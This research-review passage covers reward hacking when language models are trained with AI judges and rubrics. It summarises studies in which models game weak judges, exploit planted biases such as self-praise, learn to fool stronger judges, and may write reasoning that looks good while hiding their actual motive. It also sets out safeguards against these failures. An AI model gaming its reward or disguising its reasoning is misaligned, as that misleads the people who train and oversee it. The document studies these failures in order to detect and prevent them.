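Reinforcement learning is a stronger search for high-scoring answers. In a common version, the model writes several answers to each question, a judge scores them, and the training program makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely. After hundreds of steps, a kind of answer that the model used to give one time in a hundred can become its usual answer. Reward hacking is when a model raises its score without getting better at what the score should measure.

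Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, that judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to a separate set of medical questions. The training judge's score rose to 72%, while the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell further, from a peak of 67.5% to about 46%. Gao and colleagues had found the same rise and then decline in 2023 with learned reward models.

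If the stronger judge were merely stricter, its scores would have been lower throughout, but they wouldn't have started falling while the other judge's kept rising. Yang and colleagues concede, however, that the stronger judge's own errors could have changed as the model's style changed.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared judge models used in training with a panel of three leading models. On ordinary medical answers, GPT-4o mini, one of the judges, agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of rubric criteria. During training, they measured the share of criteria newly credited by the judge that all three panel members rejected.

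| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

So a judge that was right about most criteria on ordinary answers gave most of its new credit by mistake. The stronger judge did much better but still made mistakes. The panel can also be wrong, but its members agreed with human experts about as well as experts usually agree with one another.

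In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in the reward so they could be sure what a model was exploiting. They added a bonus to the judge's score whenever an answer had a certain feature, such as self-praise. In six of eight settings, the score with the bonus kept climbing while the score without it stalled or fell. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, Qwen3-4B scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus.

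The model took much longer to discover some biases than others. On a dataset of instruction-following tasks, it began exploiting a preference for certain words at about step 116, but a preference for self-praise only at about step 478. Early in training, the favoured words were slightly more common in good answers than in bad ones, while self-praise was less common in good answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on the real task makes features of good answers more frequent, which helps the model discover a bias towards those features. If so, models could quickly learn to exploit a preference for fluent writing and learned references when trained for truth-seeking, because both often accompany good reasoning. Six runs are too few to establish the pattern, though.

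Models trained on a judge's scores are also likely to exploit answer length. In *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) warn that less capable judges may mark very long wrong answers as correct and so mislead training. They think this risk exists even with an answer key, since their own judge had the correct answer in its prompt. The warning is a remark about their set-up, and they report no measurements to support it.

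### When the rubric is at fault

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse answers. Mahmoud and colleagues had their panel compare a model's answers before and after they trained it on medical questions with gpt-oss-120B. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

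The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for what they included. Listing what a good answer should mention is easier than listing every way it could mislead. A rubric for truth-seeking has the same weakness. If the top grade requires an answer to state what would change its conclusion, a model can learn to end every answer with "Future observations could change this view." The rubric should instead require the answer to name an observation that would distinguish between the rival theories.

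Requiring evidence for each mark also helps. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes responses that got high scores by claiming to be correct. At one point in training, all eight responses received full marks on 41.2% of prompts, so the scores no longer distinguished between them. Scores fell when the judge had to quote supporting text for each content criterion.

### Rewarding the coverage of considerations

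The truth-seeking project rewards a model for coverage, which is the share of the considerations in a human answer that the model also mentions. This avoids asking a judge for an overall grade. The alternative, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to reproduce the human text, which discourages it from raising anything the writer missed.

Suppose a human essay on Copernicus contains four considerations, and the model mentions three of them and adds two of its own. Its reward is 3/4, the same as it would have been without the extra two. An overlap measure that divided by the six distinct considerations in the two texts would give 3/6, and the model could raise its score to 3/4 by dropping its own ideas.

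The researchers trained on questions from a forum where people invite others to change their minds, a collection of books, and highly cited papers published after the model's training data ended. They attribute the improvement to much longer reasoning, which the untrained model couldn't produce even when prompted. The trained model also began writing its responses as forecasting reports with probabilities, although the researchers hadn't asked for forecasts during training.

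Because this reward only counts mentions, it has the weakness that Mahmoud and colleagues found in their rubrics.

### Transfer between measures

If truth-seeking were a single ability, training on one measure of it should improve the others. The project's researchers found that it mostly doesn't. In about half of their out-of-distribution tests, which used a measure or domain other than the training one, training was useless or harmful. No training setup improved accuracy on forecasting questions. Only two pairs showed significant transfer:

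| Domain | Trained on | Also improved |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual questions | Consistency | Clearing up confusion |
| Forecasting | Accuracy | Consistency |

Both pairs stay within one domain. The researchers also compared system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. They found zero correlation between how much a prompt helped with forecasting and how much it helped with academic review.

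The same post reports better news elsewhere. Besides the large gains from coverage training on other domains and measures, it reports gains from training on the Brier score, a measure of forecasts that averages

(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If the true chance of an event is q, the expected score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

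which is lowest when p equals q, so the model does best by reporting the real chance. Brier training clearly improved forecasts on the kind of question it used, and it also reduced over-optimization for acceptability.

These claims are hard to reconcile. The post's two successful pairs don't include coverage training or the effect of forecasting on acceptability, and "no setup improved forecasting accuracy" seems to contradict the Brier result. Perhaps the transfer tests covered only training on the project's other measures, or counted only improvements on unfamiliar questions, but the post doesn't explain. Without an explanation, a researcher shouldn't assume that either kind of training will carry over to a new measure.

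Coverage training followed by Brier training worked poorly, although coverage training should teach a model to find considerations and Brier training should teach it to turn them into a judgment. Only system prompt design worked robustly across the measures. The average Brier score ranged from 0.215 to 0.235 across prompts, while individual models scored between 0.20 and 0.27. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, and the human crowd scored 0.15.

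### Rewarding visible reasoning

A judge of truth-seeking needs to see how a model reached its conclusion. But if the judge's score is used as a reward, the model learns what kind of reasoning scores well, and the reasoning it writes may no longer show how it reached its conclusion. The dishonest LatGPT, for example, could learn to write that it has weighed the astronomical data against the Pope's word while still choosing its answer to avoid angering a clergyman.

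OpenAI said in September 2026 that its graders do not see the chain of thought, the model's written reasoning, during reinforcement learning. This removes the direct reward for reasoning that looks good, but it also means such graders can't reward truth-seeking that appears only in the reasoning.

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether rewarding good reasoning makes a model more truthful. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on factual questions, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for admitting that it didn't know, and −1 for a wrong answer. In some runs, the total reward also depended on the quality of the reasoning. They measured truthfulness as the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

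| Reward | Truthfulness | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 5.3 | 50.2 |
| Answer only | 37.2 | 56.6 |
| Answer plus reasoning | 36.1 | 59.1 |
| Answer multiplied by a reasoning bonus | 37.0 | 54.7 |
| Reasoning counted only if the answer is correct | 35.6 | 55.1 |

Rewarding only the answer improved the reasoning score by 6.4 points. Adding a separate reward for reasoning raised the score by another 2.5 points, but truthfulness fell slightly. The differences between the trained models are small, so this is weak evidence of harm, but it does show that the reasoning score can improve without answers becoming more truthful.

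Philosophical questions have no correct answer to reward, so a researcher can ask the model to put its whole argument in the final reply and reward that. A judge then reads the private reasoning only for evaluation. If the reply relies on planetary tables but the private reasoning mentions only the angry clergyman, the reply may be dishonest. The model may still learn to write arguments that merely look good, but the reward no longer encourages it to disguise its reasoning.

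### Safeguards and their limits

The first safeguard is to evaluate with a different judge from the one used in training. *Gym-Like Environment for LM Truth-Seeking* describes software that uses the same reward signals for training and evaluation, so researchers using it should keep at least one measure out of training. Wei and colleagues checked their results with three judge models from different families, and truthfulness rose by 32 to 34 points under each. However, the questions were factual and had known answers.

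Training on open-ended questions is harder to protect from models that learn to fool the judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate a stronger one, then used them to train other models. When the small judges didn't reason first, the trained models followed the usual pattern, and their scores from the stronger judge eventually fell. Models trained with reasoning judges scored very well with the stronger judge, but when the researchers read the outputs, they found that the models had learned to fool that judge too. One small Llama model also won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against its baseline on a public benchmark that used a different judge. On ordinary answers, the two kinds of small judge had differed much less in how closely they agreed with the stronger judge, so that agreement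 hadn't predicted the results of training with them.

Fresh human grades on the trained model's outputs could catch this. In the best-of-n example, 200 ordinary answers would contain about two that the judge overrates. Ten answers, each the judge's top pick from 64 attempts, would almost certainly contain at least one, and probably four or five. Graders should see new outputs at several points in training, including some with the highest judge scores. But Wen, Zhong and colleagues found that training models on human ratings made people accept more wrong answers, so graders need enough time to check each answer's argument.

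When the answer to a question will later become known, researchers can grade responses without relying on anyone's taste. They can record forecasts now and compute Brier scores once the outcomes are known, and a fluent explanation won't improve those scores. But such questions come mostly from forecasting, and the project's transfer results give little reason to think that a good forecaster will also be good at philosophy.

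Researchers can also make hacking slower or easier to notice. Yang and colleagues removed a random 30–50% of the rubric's criteria at each training step so that the model couldn't rely on any one of them. Removing 50% raised the average score the stronger judge gave late in training on science questions from 50.4% to 57.4%, but the score still dropped 16.4 points from its peak.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose an alarm that needs no second judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the researcher measures how much less likely it finds the same answers without the rubric:

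gap = average of [log p(answer | question) − log p(answer | question, rubric)]

The gap is normally negative and moves towards zero as the model absorbs the rubric. In the four main runs, it followed the panel's score closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of that score's peak. With the weak judge, the gap would have signalled the time to stop training long before the training score did. It can't reveal a flaw in the rubric itself, because a model that has fully absorbed a bad rubric will also have a gap near zero.
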